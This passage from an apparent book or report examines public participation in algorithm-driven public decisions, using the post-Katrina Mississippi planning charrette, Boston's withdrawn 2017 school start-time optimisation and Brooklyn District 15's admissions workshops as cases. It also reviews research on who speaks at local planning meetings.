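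The organisers think plans survived in some towns because somebody who had attended the Forum, especially a mayor, stayed in power. Connie Moran, the mayor of Ocean Springs, was new to the job when Katrina hit and spent years pushing the plans through. Their explanation is plausible, but Ocean Springs had other advantages. Carpenter (2015), in *Resilience in Planning*, compared neighbourhoods in four of the towns. In the historic part of Ocean Springs, the median household income before the storm was about $48,000, and Katrina damaged 13 per cent of the land. In the part of East Biloxi that Carpenter studied, the figures were about $19,000 and 48 per cent. A committed mayor might have achieved much less in East Biloxi.

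The charrette's effect on what people built is hard to judge. The cottages and the new codes can be traced to it fairly directly, but all eleven towns took part, so there is no similar town on that coast that planned without a charrette to compare them with.

### Critics and organisers

*Evaluating New Urbanist Plans in Post-Katrina Mississippi* (2009), an early evaluation and the harshest, examined the longer-term plans that communities in Harrison County made in the two years after the storm. Some plans included New Urbanist principles and others had almost none. It concluded that the consultants' good intentions had "primarily failed", and that many communities were unhappy with designs that did not suit their circumstances. Two years is a short time to judge a town plan, and Duany had written in 2005 that the work would take a generation or more. Bay St. Louis and Ocean Springs later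 gave some support to his view, but the long timescale does not answer the complaint that the plans were wrong for people who needed housing. Duany had called the destruction "a blessing in disguise", because other places would still have to do the demolition.

Critics also objected to who had taken part. The organisers concede in their anniversary account that the teams worked with mayors because residents were scattered. Residents were hard to reach six weeks after the storm, but a slower process nearby reached people who had left. The Forum had given planning teams only to the towns and cities, so Harrison County brought in staff and students from Ohio State University to plan for areas outside them. *Citizen Engagement in Post-Hurricane Katrina Planning in Harrison County, Mississippi* (Evans-Cowley and Gough, 2008) describes how the team posted newsletters to every property owner, set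 up a free phone line, and knocked on doors in rental housing and trailer parks. At Henderson Point, where fewer than 20 people still lived, more than 400 came to the first meeting. Residents used electronic keypads to vote on pictures of possible development. The team then wrote a draft, sent it out for comment and brought a revised version to a second meeting a few months later.

Evans-Cowley and Gough are not neutral judges, because they are describing their own project and also wrote the critical evaluation of the New Urbanist plans. High turnout also doesn't show that anyone later built what participants asked for. But it does show that distance alone need not keep people out if organizers have a few more months and send a lot of mail.

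The most lasting criticism concerns poverty. The plans called for socially mixed neighbourhoods with daily needs within walking distance, and Architectural Record reported at the time that the sessions focused on low-income development. Talen, in *New urbanism, social equity, and the challenge of post-katrina rebuilding in Mississippi*, compared these aims with reality and argued that physical design alone could not achieve them. When the article won an award, the movement's own organisation publicised it, including the judges' view that New Urbanists must become advocates for social equity as well as designers.

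Residents' opinions divided along similar lines. Carpenter interviewed people about all the planning that followed the storm, including the Forum. Those who found it inclusive came mainly from Ocean Springs. People in East Biloxi were more likely to say that it had shut out whole sections of the population and favoured beautification over social services. Ten years after Katrina, the head of a nonprofit there told KPBS (2015) that the area had received three community plans but still had the same basic economic inequalities. According to the Mississippi Center for Justice's *Foster a Resilient Recovery*, some poorer communities did organise to object and propose their own priorities, but they had to do so while rebuilding their lives.

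Defenders of the Forum say that it widened people's ideas of what was possible. *Redefining The New Urbanism In The Context Of Katrina* (Lydon, 2006) quotes the publisher of Biloxi's newspaper as saying that the planners had brought "catalyst projects" that gave people something to think about. The newspaper's owner was connected to the Forum's main funder. Twenty years later, a developer who had worked for the governor's commission said that the Forum had had much the same effect on other developers. Duany still regards the event as a triumph, but would now assign some designers to sites further inland. Many residents moved, and much of the new development went about ten miles north, to places that the Forum had not planned for.

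### Who comes to planning meetings

The Forum's organisers left no count of the residents who spoke, by age, income or anything else. Researchers know much more about who speaks at ordinary planning meetings. The main study, *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019), used the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. Massachusetts law requires detailed minutes, and most towns in the area record the name and address of everyone who speaks. The researchers took every hearing about a project with more than one new home, noted whether each speaker supported or opposed it, and looked for the speakers in the state's voter records, where they found 2,580 of the 3,123.

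| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections voted in | 50% | 27% |

Voter records do not show who owns a home, so the researchers matched the 85 speakers in a single town, Arlington, to property deeds. Homeowners made up 78 per cent of the speakers and 61 per cent of the town. The sample is small, but later studies with far more people also found a gap.

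Speakers' views were more lopsided than their ages. Sixty-three per cent of comments opposed the new housing and under 15 per cent supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56 per cent of voters in these places voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. The two figures measure different things, since a person can sincerely support affordable housing in general and oppose a particular block next door. But a board that heard only from speakers at its meetings would get a poor idea of what the town thought about housing.

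The study gives a reason to doubt that recruiting a more representative group would solve the problem. Among those who spoke, older people were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project, and men were no more likely than women. Einstein and colleagues attribute the opposition mainly to who had something at stake. The drawbacks of a new building, such as traffic, fall on a few neighbours who know about it, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone looking for a home. Some of the people who would move in live in another town and don't know the meeting is happening.

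Online meetings during the pandemic tested whether inconvenience was the problem. Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021), in *Still Muted*, repeated the study for those held in the same region between March and September 2020. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among speakers than among voters in general, and the share of people over 50 was 22 points higher. Support for new housing was 13 per cent, almost the same as before. Renters and parents of young children had other worries during those months, so the result might understate what online meetings can do in normal times.

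A larger study avoids some of this difficulty. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities. Speakers were again older than other registered voters, and 62 per cent were white, compared with 46 per cent of those other voters. About a quarter of the speakers came more than once, and they made 62 per cent of all appearances. Of the 96 cities that had let people speak remotely, 61 later stopped, at different times, so Martin and Venugopal could compare cities that had stopped with cities that had not yet done so. They estimate that ending remote access reduced the number of speakers per meeting by about two, from a usual 16, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The overall mix of speakers did not clearly change. In cities where speakers had been older,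 their average age fell after remote access ended, and in the other cities it seems to have risen. Remote access may therefore help different people in different places, which would be worthwhile, but it doesn't produce a representative meeting.

### What carries over to algorithms

All these figures come from hearings, where a person speaks for a few minutes. A charrette lasts several days, so it would probably draw an even less typical group. When an algorithm uses a city's complaints data, the people who attend may also be the people who call the complaints line, and then nobody in the room would notice what the data was missing.

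The comparison with town planning is weakest on the visibility of effects. The woman in Gulfport could hear a proposal about a railway and work out what it meant for her own street, but a model's effects are spread over people who may never learn that anyone used it. In the invented city with too few housing inspectors, a landlord learns about the inspection list when an inspector arrives, while a tenant whose building just misses the list learns nothing. The landlord therefore has a reason to attend the charrette and the tenant has none, much as neighbours turn up to oppose a block of flats and its future residents do not. A table of each draft's effects helps only the people who have already come. The organisers would have to find the rest, as the Ohio State team did.

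A data science charrette's decisions should be easier to carry out than Mississippi's plans, which depended on thousands of landowners, federal flood rules and private money. An agency that runs its own model can change the target outcome without asking anyone, even if it still needs money for repairs. But the change would also be easy to reverse. A new head of housing could retrain the model in an afternoon with no visible difference on the street, whereas the pavements in Bay St. Louis will still be there under the next mayor.

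## Boston: school start times set by optimisation

Boston's school district sets its own start times, so it could introduce a new timetable on its own. On 7 December 2017 the district announced new times for its 125 schools. It chose them using an optimisation algorithm built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), after asking parents and staff for more than a year what they wanted. On 22 December, after angry meetings and a petition with more than 8,000 names, the superintendent withdrew the plan.

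### Why start times decide what the buses cost

A bus that drops pupils at a school opening at 7:30 can collect a second load for a school that opens at 8:30, and perhaps a third for one that opens at 9:30. If all three schools opened at 8:30, the same work would take three buses.

In 1990 Boston sorted its schools into those three start times and planned to rotate them every five years. The rotation never happened, and most schools kept their start times, according to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), the MIT team's main account of the project. By 2017, 74 per cent of high-school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time.

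The district could not easily fix this, because staff drew the bus routes by hand and had no quick way to tell what a new timetable would cost. Transport already took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. The district held an open competition for a better method, and the MIT team won with a program whose routes needed 530 buses instead of 650. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million without lengthening the average ride.

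Once the team could use a computer to calculate the cost of bus routes, it could do the same for school start times. When it let the start times change as well as the routes, it found a timetable that needed only 450 buses.

### The model

The model gives each school one start time from a permitted list and adds up everything that is bad about the resulting timetable. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for the times that minimise

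total cost = Σₖ wₖ × [ Σ cₖ(S, t_S) + Σ cₖ(S, t_S; S′, t_S′) ]

Here S is a school and t_S is the start time the model gives it. Each k is one of the district's goals, such as cheap transport or more sleep for teenagers, and wₖ is the weight officials put on that goal. The term cₖ(S, t_S) measures how bad the time is for school S alone, and cₖ(S, t_S; S′, t_S′) is a cost that depends on the times of two schools. The model adds up the first over all schools and the second over all pairs.

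A high school that starts before 8:00 has a single-school cost. The pair costs are mostly a rough measure of how well two schools can share buses, added up over pairs of trips, each made up of one trip for each school. A pair of trips has a cost of −1, which counts as a reward, if a bus could start the second trip as soon as it finished the first. The cost rises linearly to 0 as the wait between the trips grows to a set limit, and it is also 0 if no bus could make both trips. A further term spreads the start times across the morning.

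An invented case with three schools shows how the sum works. High school H fills ten buses, elementary school E fills six and elementary school F fills four. Each can open at 7:30 or 8:30. H can share buses with E or F if they open at a different time from H, but E and F are too far apart to share with each other. Without sharing, the district needs 20 buses. Sharing saves six buses when H and E open at different times, so their pair cost is −6. It saves four when H and F do, so theirs is −4.

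H opens at 7:30 and the two elementary schools at 8:30, so the district needs 20 − 6 − 4 = 10 buses. If one point is the yearly cost of a bus, and officials judge an early start for H to be as bad as paying for 20 buses, the present timetable scores 10 + 20 = 30 points. Moving H to 8:30 and both elementary schools to 7:30 still requires ten buses but removes the penalty for H, so the total falls to 10, lower than for any other timetable.

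That answer changes the morning schedule of every family in the district, and the sum doesn't account for this. Suppose officials add another single-school cost, a fixed number of points for each school whose start time changes.

| Timetable | Buses | Total if a move costs 0 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 8 | If it costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move all three schools | 10 | **10** | 25 | 34 | 46 |
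| Move H and E | 14 | 14 | **24** | 30 | 38 |
| Move H only | 20 | 20 | 25 | **28** | 32 |
| Move none | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | **30** |

As the cost of changing a school's start time rises, the cheapest timetable changes the times of three schools, then two, then one, then none. The other four possible timetables are never the cheapest. The software does the arithmetic correctly every time, but it can't determine the cost of a change.

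With 125 schools, there are too many possible timetables to check them all. The team's program picks a school or a small group of schools at random, finds the best times for them while the others stay fixed, and repeats this until the timetable stops improving. It then starts again from other random timetables and keeps the best result. This doesn't guarantee the best possible timetable, but it came close in the team's tests on invented districts.

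### What parents said they wanted

The district asked parents and staff to score every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale of 1 to 7. The MIT team rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. It then averaged the scores within each school, counting parents twice as much as staff, and averaged across schools, weighting each by enrolment. This gave any timetable a single preference score.

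The team could then plot that score against the number of buses a timetable would need. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. District officials had never been able to quantify this kind of trade-off.

People also disagreed within schools, so any start time at any school would have had supporters and critics. On average they liked starts between 8:00 and 8:30. But at Boston Renaissance, which opened at 7:30, parents' first choices were spread across the morning, and only 17 per cent chose the existing time.

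Officials therefore stopped trying to maximise the preference score and turned to broader goals that they believed people shared: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils leaving after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and transport savings to spend in classrooms, all distributed fairly. The decision was understandable given the curve, but it meant that the target left out most of what people had told the district about their own mornings.

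The survey also had lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged pupils. To make the averages more stable where few people had replied, the team added three imaginary parents with the district's average opinions to every school. At a school where three real parents answered, the imaginary ones therefore made up half of the parents' average. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not show whether richer and poorer households want different times for their younger children because of their work schedules, so the district published its plan without knowing this.

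### Two weeks in December

The district had consulted widely by the usual standards. It reached about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. Boston Public Schools reported in its slides that about 2,100 staff and the parents of about 7,500 pupils had answered the survey.

On 6 December the School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously approved a policy that listed the goals. The district announced the times for each school the next day. Citizens for Public Schools (2018), an advocacy group, complained that officials had never revealed the actual changes in 18 months of engagement. In a statement that the Boston Teachers Union published, parents and students in the Boston Education Justice Alliance agreed that most parents had supported later start times for high schools. But they said nobody had asked them about earlier start times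 for elementary schools or about what data went into the algorithm.

The plan changed the start times of 105 of the 125 schools (84 per cent). It would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 per cent to 6, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33 per cent to 15. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account of the project, reports a median change of an hour and savings of $12 million a year. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) counted 17 schools that would open at least two hours earlier.

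The Mendell Elementary School, one of the schools WBUR visited, would have let its pupils out at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, a lawyer whose wife also works, expected that his five-year-old would spend up to 11 hours a day there and that he would pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other children, would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30. The district had promised to protect schools like it, and its families had said in the survey that they wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30. But one parent there was delighted, because her three children would be home earlier.

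More than 80 people signed up to complain at the next School Committee meeting, GBH (2017) reported. "You asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted," one mother told the members. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, said she already couldn't afford after-school programmes and asked who was going to pay. Protesters carried signs that read "Families over algorithms".

The district hurriedly arranged ten more meetings for the week before Christmas. On 22 December Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times in a letter, reprinted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. He still thought the plan would help pupils academically, but wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

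### Equal start times and unequal burdens

Chang had defended the plan as fairer. Among elementary pupils, he said, 10 per cent of white children started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black children and 27 per cent of Latino children. Under the plan, just under half of each group would start that early. The plan would close the gap by giving many more children of every race an early start.

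Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, gives figures more favourable to the plan in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, a Regulatory Review article that discusses the district's equity analysis. She writes that 39 per cent of white pupils had a start between 8:00 and 9:00, the time most parents prize, and that under the plan about 54 per cent of every major racial group would have one. QUEST, a parents' group, claims in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* that every group would lose such starts. Both claims can't be true of the same pupils, but Goodman's figures may cover all ages and QUEST's only the younger children, since the plan moved high schools later and many elementary schools earlier.

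The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan for reasons that don't depend on which count is right. It wrote a joint letter with the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice and a community council in East Boston, covered by Boston.com in *Read the letter from the NAACP* (2017). The three groups welcomed later starts for high schools. But they argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, and so are less able to arrange their lives around a school day that ends at 1:15 or 1:55, or to pay for care afterwards. The equity analysis would record two families with a 1:55 finish as equally treated, even if one parent worked from home and could manage, while the other worked an hourly shift and had to buy two or three hours of childcare a day or lose the shift.

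The district had been unable to answer this question with its survey. After the withdrawal, in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee asked for an equity assessment that covered more than the distribution of start times. They also said that the district should not balance its transport budget by burdening its youngest pupils.

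They also had a point about the research. Chang had told WBUR that many studies supported earlier starts for elementary schools, but a few days later he and members of the School Committee acknowledged that little research existed on how such early starts affect young children.

The MIT team noticed that the protesters were not typical of the district, a problem ordinary planning meetings share. Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* describes a photograph of the protesters in which nearly everyone is white, though only about 15 per cent of the district's pupils are. The photograph is a reason to doubt that the protesters represented Boston, but it doesn't refute the objections raised by the civil rights groups and Rodriguez. High-school students, whom the plan was supposed to help most, were also divided. Many celebrated online, but according to Citizens for Public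 Schools, a youth programme surveyed about three dozen students and found that all of them opposed the plan. Some needed to collect younger siblings or get to a job.

Withdrawing the plan hurt people too. The teachers' union, which welcomed the decision, noted that it was bad news for families who had looked forward to later high school start times and for schools whose day still ended after 4:10 p.m. The old inequalities in start times also remained.

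### Would it have helped to let people try the model?

Joi Ito, of the MIT Media Lab, thinks parents never understood what the algorithm was for. He had signed a newspaper article criticising the plan, but changed his mind after the MIT team asked to meet him. He doubts that privileged families would have volunteered to give up good start times, but believes people who knew the goals would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole. After the plan collapsed, the *Boston Globe* published a simulation that let readers vary cost, parents' preferences and student health and see the results. Ito thinks it would have been extremely useful from the start. He also suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of residents debates a policy for several days.

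Ito is only partly persuasive, because Banfield could have understood the goals perfectly and still had nobody to collect his son at 1:55.

 

A better argument for showing people a draft is that officials would have learned from it. In the survey, people had given their favourite times without being told the trade-offs or how one school's time would affect another's. Parents who had seen a trial timetable in the spring could have raised the case of the Henderson School, or of families with children at three schools, while the weights could still be changed. Goodman, who makes a similar argument, thinks that if people had worked repeatedly with drafts of the model, they might have put stability ahead of change. She accepts that this would have meant less equity.

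The same researchers later tried something similar in San Francisco. Delarue told Darden Ideas to Action that they had learned in Boston to let people who know a district explore what is possible. They simplified the estimate of bus costs, which cut the time needed to compute a timetable from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. Officials set their own constraints by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet and looked at the results. In 2021 the district changed the start times of all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the team's study of the project. In a survey a year later, a majority of elementary-school parents and staff approved.

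The San Francisco case is encouraging, but it differed from Boston in too many ways to be conclusive. A state law required later starts, the pandemic had already closed the classrooms, and no school had to open before 7:50. It is also unclear how much ordinary parents used the tools. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) lists parents among the users, while the Darden account describes a tool for policymakers.

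Drossman and colleagues have since tested whether a chatbot could replace the spreadsheet. They had language models play principals, parents and officials with hidden preferences, in nearly 3,500 conversations about a ten-school version of San Francisco's problem. The chatbot found the timetable that best suited its user 17 per cent of the time after one exchange, and 65 per cent after a full conversation. This supports showing people several drafts instead of asking once. But each simulated user was looking for its own best timetable, and none had to accept a worse one to benefit other families.

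### Too much change, or the wrong objective?

Goodman also considers the possibility that too many families would have found the change unacceptable, however well the district explained it. Chang blamed the disruption in his letter, and the project's later account gives the same reason. Bertsimas said in 2019 that parents struggle to take the wider view when a change hurts their own children, according to K-12 Dive. Families also had only nine months to prepare.

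But the size of the change depended on the objective, and the model could have counted disruption. Bertsimas and colleagues list a cost for moving a school away from its current time among the possibilities they explored with the district, and it works like the extra cost in the three-school example. Limiting such moves was not among the main goals that officials drew from their consultation. A pair cost could also have kept schools that share many siblings on compatible times.

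Chang said that the district could not make meaningful changes without affecting most schools. That may be true of the whole plan, which included large savings. Yet the MIT team had found that Boston could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost. If the district had given up some of the $12 million in savings, it might have kept the same hours at more schools. Nobody seems to have published a timetable to test this. Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, asked the district to list the options it had considered and the cost of each, which would have been a good first step towards testing it.

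On this evidence, the missing stability cost explains more of the failure than poor communication does. Letting residents test a draft would probably have been the easiest way to discover the omission. It would not have satisfied everyone, because opinions within schools were so divided that any schedule would have had losers. Martin said in Education Week's *What's Stopping Later School Start Times That Support Teen Sleep* (2023) that an algorithm will not help make sure that everybody is heard.

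Early on, the public had some influence over one of the four decisions, the target outcome, but only in general terms. Officials chose the weights and the measure of fairness. Residents had the most power at the end, when they could stop the plan but not redesign it.

### Explanation and appeal in the contract

Families who disliked their new time had nowhere to take their complaint. The district's website listed after-school programmes, letters to employers and a transfer to another school as options, but not rerunning the model for a single school.

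Goodman proposes that governments ask for explanation and recourse when they procure an algorithm through a contract or competition. She imagines a tool for Boston that would show how changing the result for one person or neighbourhood would affect the rest of the system. The district did not ask for such a tool in its competition, so the winners had no reason to build one.

Such a tool looks feasible, because the program already works by changing a few schools at a time while the others stay fixed. In the three-school example, if the district had moved all three schools and F asked for its old time back, granting the request would take four more buses. The same request from E would take six. Parents could then debate whether the exception was worth the money.

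The district would still need a rule for deciding which requests to grant. If E and F both succeed, the number of buses doubles from ten to twenty. Without a rule, the exceptions would tend to go to the schools with the most persistent parents. Bertsimas and colleagues say piecemeal changes to start times can already work this way.

### Boston since 2017

Chang promised a new timetable for later years, and eventually resigned. The district kept the routing algorithm and continued working with the MIT team. It could also use the software to estimate how other policies would affect its transport costs. *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* uses data from summer 2019 to plan school assignments, bus routes and start times together for a special-education programme, a much smaller problem than a whole city's timetable. Boston had not revived the citywide plan by 2021, when San Francisco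 made its own changes. The San Francisco study describes those changes as the first in the United States to be driven by optimisation.

By 2026 parents were complaining about late buses. At a hearing in March, the district's head of transport said he was working to hire and train more drivers (Wintersmith, 2026, *Boston Public School parents rail about late school buses at hearing*). Punctuality was still a worry on the first day of school that September (Adame and Hassan, 2026, *Parents, students approach Boston's first day of school with excitement*).

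Neither report names the routing algorithm as a cause. A connection is plausible, though, because a bus that serves several schools can carry a delay from one to the next. The MIT team knew this and scheduled buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell to absorb delays. But the routes also depend on having a driver for every bus.

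## Brooklyn: public workshops on middle-school admissions

In one Brooklyn district, a group of parents, teachers, pupils and officials wrote the admission rule that an algorithm now applies, after a year of public meetings. In Boston, by contrast, officials asked families what they wanted and then set the weights themselves. New York City adopted nearly all of the Brooklyn group's proposals in September 2018. They changed how schools rank their applicants but kept the same matching procedure.

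### How New York matches pupils to schools

New York uses a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each family lists schools in order of preference, and each school has a ranked list of its applicants. Every pupil first applies to their favourite school. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps the ones highest on its list and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their own lists. Each school compares its new applicants with the pupils it is holding, and may reject someone it accepted earlier. When the rejections stop, the provisional places become final.

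Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Ben and Cara both prefer X, then Y, then Z. Ana prefers Y, then X, then Z. Ana comes from a low-income family and has the lowest grades of the three, and Ben has the highest. If all three schools rank by grades, the match runs as follows:

1. Ben and Cara apply to X, and Ana applies to Y. X keeps Ben and rejects Cara. Y keeps Ana for now.
2. Cara applies to Y, which ranks her above Ana. Y takes Cara and drops Ana.
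3. Ana applies to X, which keeps Ben.
4. Ana applies to Z and gets the seat.

Now suppose the schools put low-income pupils first and rank everyone else by lottery, and Ben draws a better number than Cara. The first round is the same. In the second, Y keeps Ana, and Cara ends up at Z. Ana moves from her last choice to her first, although nobody's preferences have changed. If Cara had drawn the better number, she would have gone to X and Ben to Z.

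Economists like deferred acceptance because families can safely list schools in their true order of preference. When the schools ranked by grades, Cara lost nothing by trying X first, because she still got Y even though Ana had applied there before her. The result is also "stable", meaning that no school turns a pupil away and gives the seat to someone lower on its list. But these guarantees hold whether a school ranks pupils by grades, income or a lottery. People have to choose which ranking to use, and that choice was the main thing the public argued about in Brooklyn.

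### From neighbourhood schools to selection

Community School District 15 includes Park Slope, which is mostly white and well off, Red Hook, with its large public housing project, and Sunset Park, home to many Latino and Chinese immigrants. Its middle schools once admitted pupils by address. Around 2000 the district began letting families choose schools, partly to keep middle-class children who were leaving after elementary school, and the schools began selecting their pupils. By 2018, ten of the 11 middle schools had competitive admissions, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *To desegregate Brownstone Brooklyn middle schools, high scores, good grades no longer*. Their criteria, known as screens, included grades, test scores, auditions, lateness and attendance. Some schools had also considered whether a family came on a tour, which is easier for parents who can take a morning off work.

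WXY Studio's *D15 Diversity Plan* (2018) acknowledges that the policy worked for a few years. More white families applied, and the schools became more mixed. But the rules did nothing to maintain that balance, and the schools became segregated again. Between 2007 and 2017 the number of white pupils almost doubled, and three popular schools took 70 per cent of the increase.

Local parents, school leaders and politicians campaigned for years against the growing segregation, and two middle schools changed their own admissions. In the summer of 2017 the city's Department of Education provided $150,000 for a public planning process, City Limits reported. The money went to WXY, which calls itself an architecture and urban design practice and is described by the City of New York as an urban planning firm. District 15 is an unusually direct test of the idea behind a data science charrette because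 urban planners ran public workshops on what should go into an algorithm.

### A year of meetings

The department and WXY set up a working group of 16, including parents, teachers, community organisations, department officials and the principal of M.S. 51, one of the three popular schools. Two pupils from the group IntegrateNYC also took part. WXY held four large public events and more than 80 smaller meetings, some of them in Spanish or Mandarin. WXY Studio's project page, *D15 Diversity Plan*, says the firm provided childcare, food, transit passes and live translation at every event. Participants worked with interactive models and workbooks, and saw on maps how screens filtered out Black and Latino pupils.

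The process was slower than a charrette, and the working group wrote the proposals between meetings. The group asked the city to simulate how other admission rules would affect integration, but only as part of later monitoring.

Although the meetings offered childcare and translation, they drew more people from the wealthier and whiter neighbourhoods. WXY Studio concedes that Latino, Asian-American and public housing residents were underrepresented at the large events and in the survey. This mattered because opinions on screens differed by neighbourhood. Survey respondents as a whole raised concerns about removing all of them, while those from Sunset Park, the most populous neighbourhood, clearly opposed screens.

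The planners held extra meetings in underrepresented communities and weighted the survey results to give their concerns more prominence. That was reasonable, since a survey filled in mostly by Park Slope residents is a poor guide to the district's views. But weighting can't recover the views of people who never replied, and it gave the organisers some influence over the most disputed question.

People agreed more about the rest. Every neighbourhood strongly supported priority for low-income pupils and those learning English, and many people wanted to keep the right to choose a school. On screens, Chalkbeat (2022) reported that some parents at the meetings argued that selection rewarded merit, while others said affluent families should stop hoarding privilege. A parent in the district later complained in Reason that under the new system "student performance no longer matters", which was correct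 as a description of admissions. Cohen argues against selection because it magnifies inequalities from children's homes and earlier schools. Both arguments have some force, because a ten-year-old's grades reflect both effort and advantage, so a school that ranks by grades rewards both.

### The rule they wrote

The working group proposed removing every screen and keeping school choice. Pupils who came from low-income families, were learning English or lived in temporary housing would have priority for 52 per cent of the seats at each school. That figure matched the share of the district's pupils who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. A lottery would replace the old rankings. The group did not propose stricter controls on choice, partly because it did not want the work of integration to fall mainly on families of colour.

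It also set deadlines. After two years, the district would check whether each school was attracting enough priority applicants to fill the 52 per cent. After four years, every school should have between 40 and 75 per cent low-income pupils. If any did not, the community would plan again.

The department accepted 60 of the 64 recommendations, which also covered matters such as discipline and teacher training. It did not accept the recommendation to reduce class sizes.

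The public therefore influenced three of the four decisions before the new rule took effect. Deferred acceptance has no training data, but it does use records, and the group removed grades, test scores and attendance from the records schools could use. The group also set a target outcome, the share of priority pupils, and wrote the tests for the evaluation. There was little dispute over the action, an offer of a place.

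This was formally a consultation, because the department could have rejected everything. In practice, the department let the working group do the drafting and accepted nearly everything it wrote, so the group had far more power than Boston's parents had over start times. But the group had only 16 members, some of them officials, and other workshop attendees did not share this power.

### Segregation before and after

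The first pupils admitted by lottery started in September 2019. WXY Studio's *District 15 Diversity Plan Evaluation & Reflection* (2024) gives the share of pupils at each school who met the criteria for priority. The district average was 56 per cent in 2018–19 and 59 per cent in 2022–23.

| School | 2018–19 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Math & Science Exploratory | 28% | 47% |
| New Voices | 30% | 46% |
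| M.S. 51 | 33% | 60% |
| Brooklyn Collaborative | 60% | 42% |
| M.S. 88 | 81% | 65% |
| Sunset Park Prep | 93% | 92% |
| I.S. 136 | 95% | 91% |

The year before the plan, District 15's middle schools were the second most segregated by income among the city's 32 districts. By 2022–23 they ranked 19th. The ranking uses a dissimilarity index, which measures how much each school's share of priority pupils differs from the district's.

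WXY was evaluating a process it had run itself, and its before-and-after comparison can't separate the plan's effects from those of other events, including the pandemic. But the district's elementary schools, which the plan did not cover, remained the most segregated in the city. This suggests that the middle schools did not become more mixed just because the neighbourhoods had.

Two teams of economists compared the change in District 15 with the change in other New York districts over the same years, to rule out anything that affected all districts equally. Margolis, Dench and Hashim (2023), in *Economic and Racial Integration Through School Choice in New York City*, found that the plan reduced economic segregation in sixth grade, the first year of middle school, by 55 per cent and racial segregation by 38 per cent. Angrist and Idoux (2021), in *Selective Admissions and School Segregation*,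 put the reductions at 24 and 16 per cent. They say their results differ from those in an earlier version of the Margolis study mainly because their measure accounts for white and high-income pupils who left the public schools. Later figures from the same project, in the William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Segregation in New York City*, are 30 and 13 per cent.

The estimates vary widely, but all show a substantial fall in economic segregation. Angrist and Idoux saw no notable change in districts without a plan, so the new admission rule is the most likely cause.

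The details of the rule seem to have mattered. In the same year, District 3 in Manhattan kept its screens and reserved a quarter of the seats at some schools for low-income pupils with weak results. Angrist and Idoux found that economic segregation there fell by only 9 per cent, and Margolis and colleagues found no significant change. Lotteries alone may not reduce segregation much either. *The Effect of Centralized-Admission School Lotteries on Between-School Segregation* (Saltmarsh and Liu, 2025) found that, across the 300 largest American school districts, centralised lotteries raised Black pupils' exposure to white pupils by just 1.6 percentage points.

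None of these studies measures the effect of the workshops. Officials could have imposed the same rule without them, and nobody has tested whether the workshops made families more willing to accept it.

The result also depended on which schools families listed, since priority only helps pupils at schools they apply to. After the change, low-income pupils with below-average test scores applied to more competitive schools, probably because they now had a better chance of getting in. Angrist and Idoux estimate that the plan would have been only a third as effective if families had kept their old lists. Better-off families also listed more schools, with the share of pupils without priority who listed 11 or 12 rising from 5 to 61 per cent.

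But the two most isolated schools in the table, both in Sunset Park, barely changed. *Integrating New York City Schools* (Idoux, 2022) estimates that admission criteria account for about half of the segregation in the city's middle schools. The rest comes from families' preferences and where they live.

### Who left, and how pupils did

During the workshops, some families worried that many others would leave the district's public schools. WXY Studio reports that the district's middle-school enrolment fell by 11 per cent in the four years after 2018–19, compared with 14 per cent across the city. The smaller fall does not rule out losses caused by the plan, because in the years before it the district had been growing by 4 to 6 per cent a year while the city's numbers hardly moved.

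Angrist and Idoux found that the plan raised the share of pupils enrolling outside the public system by about eight percentage points among both white and high-income pupils, from 18 and 17 per cent respectively. Hispanic and Asian pupils were no more likely to leave than before, and Black pupils were less likely to. The departures halved the plan's effect on segregation. Angrist and Idoux link them to the test scores of future classmates, which were lower on average at the schools that now offered places to white and high-income pupils.

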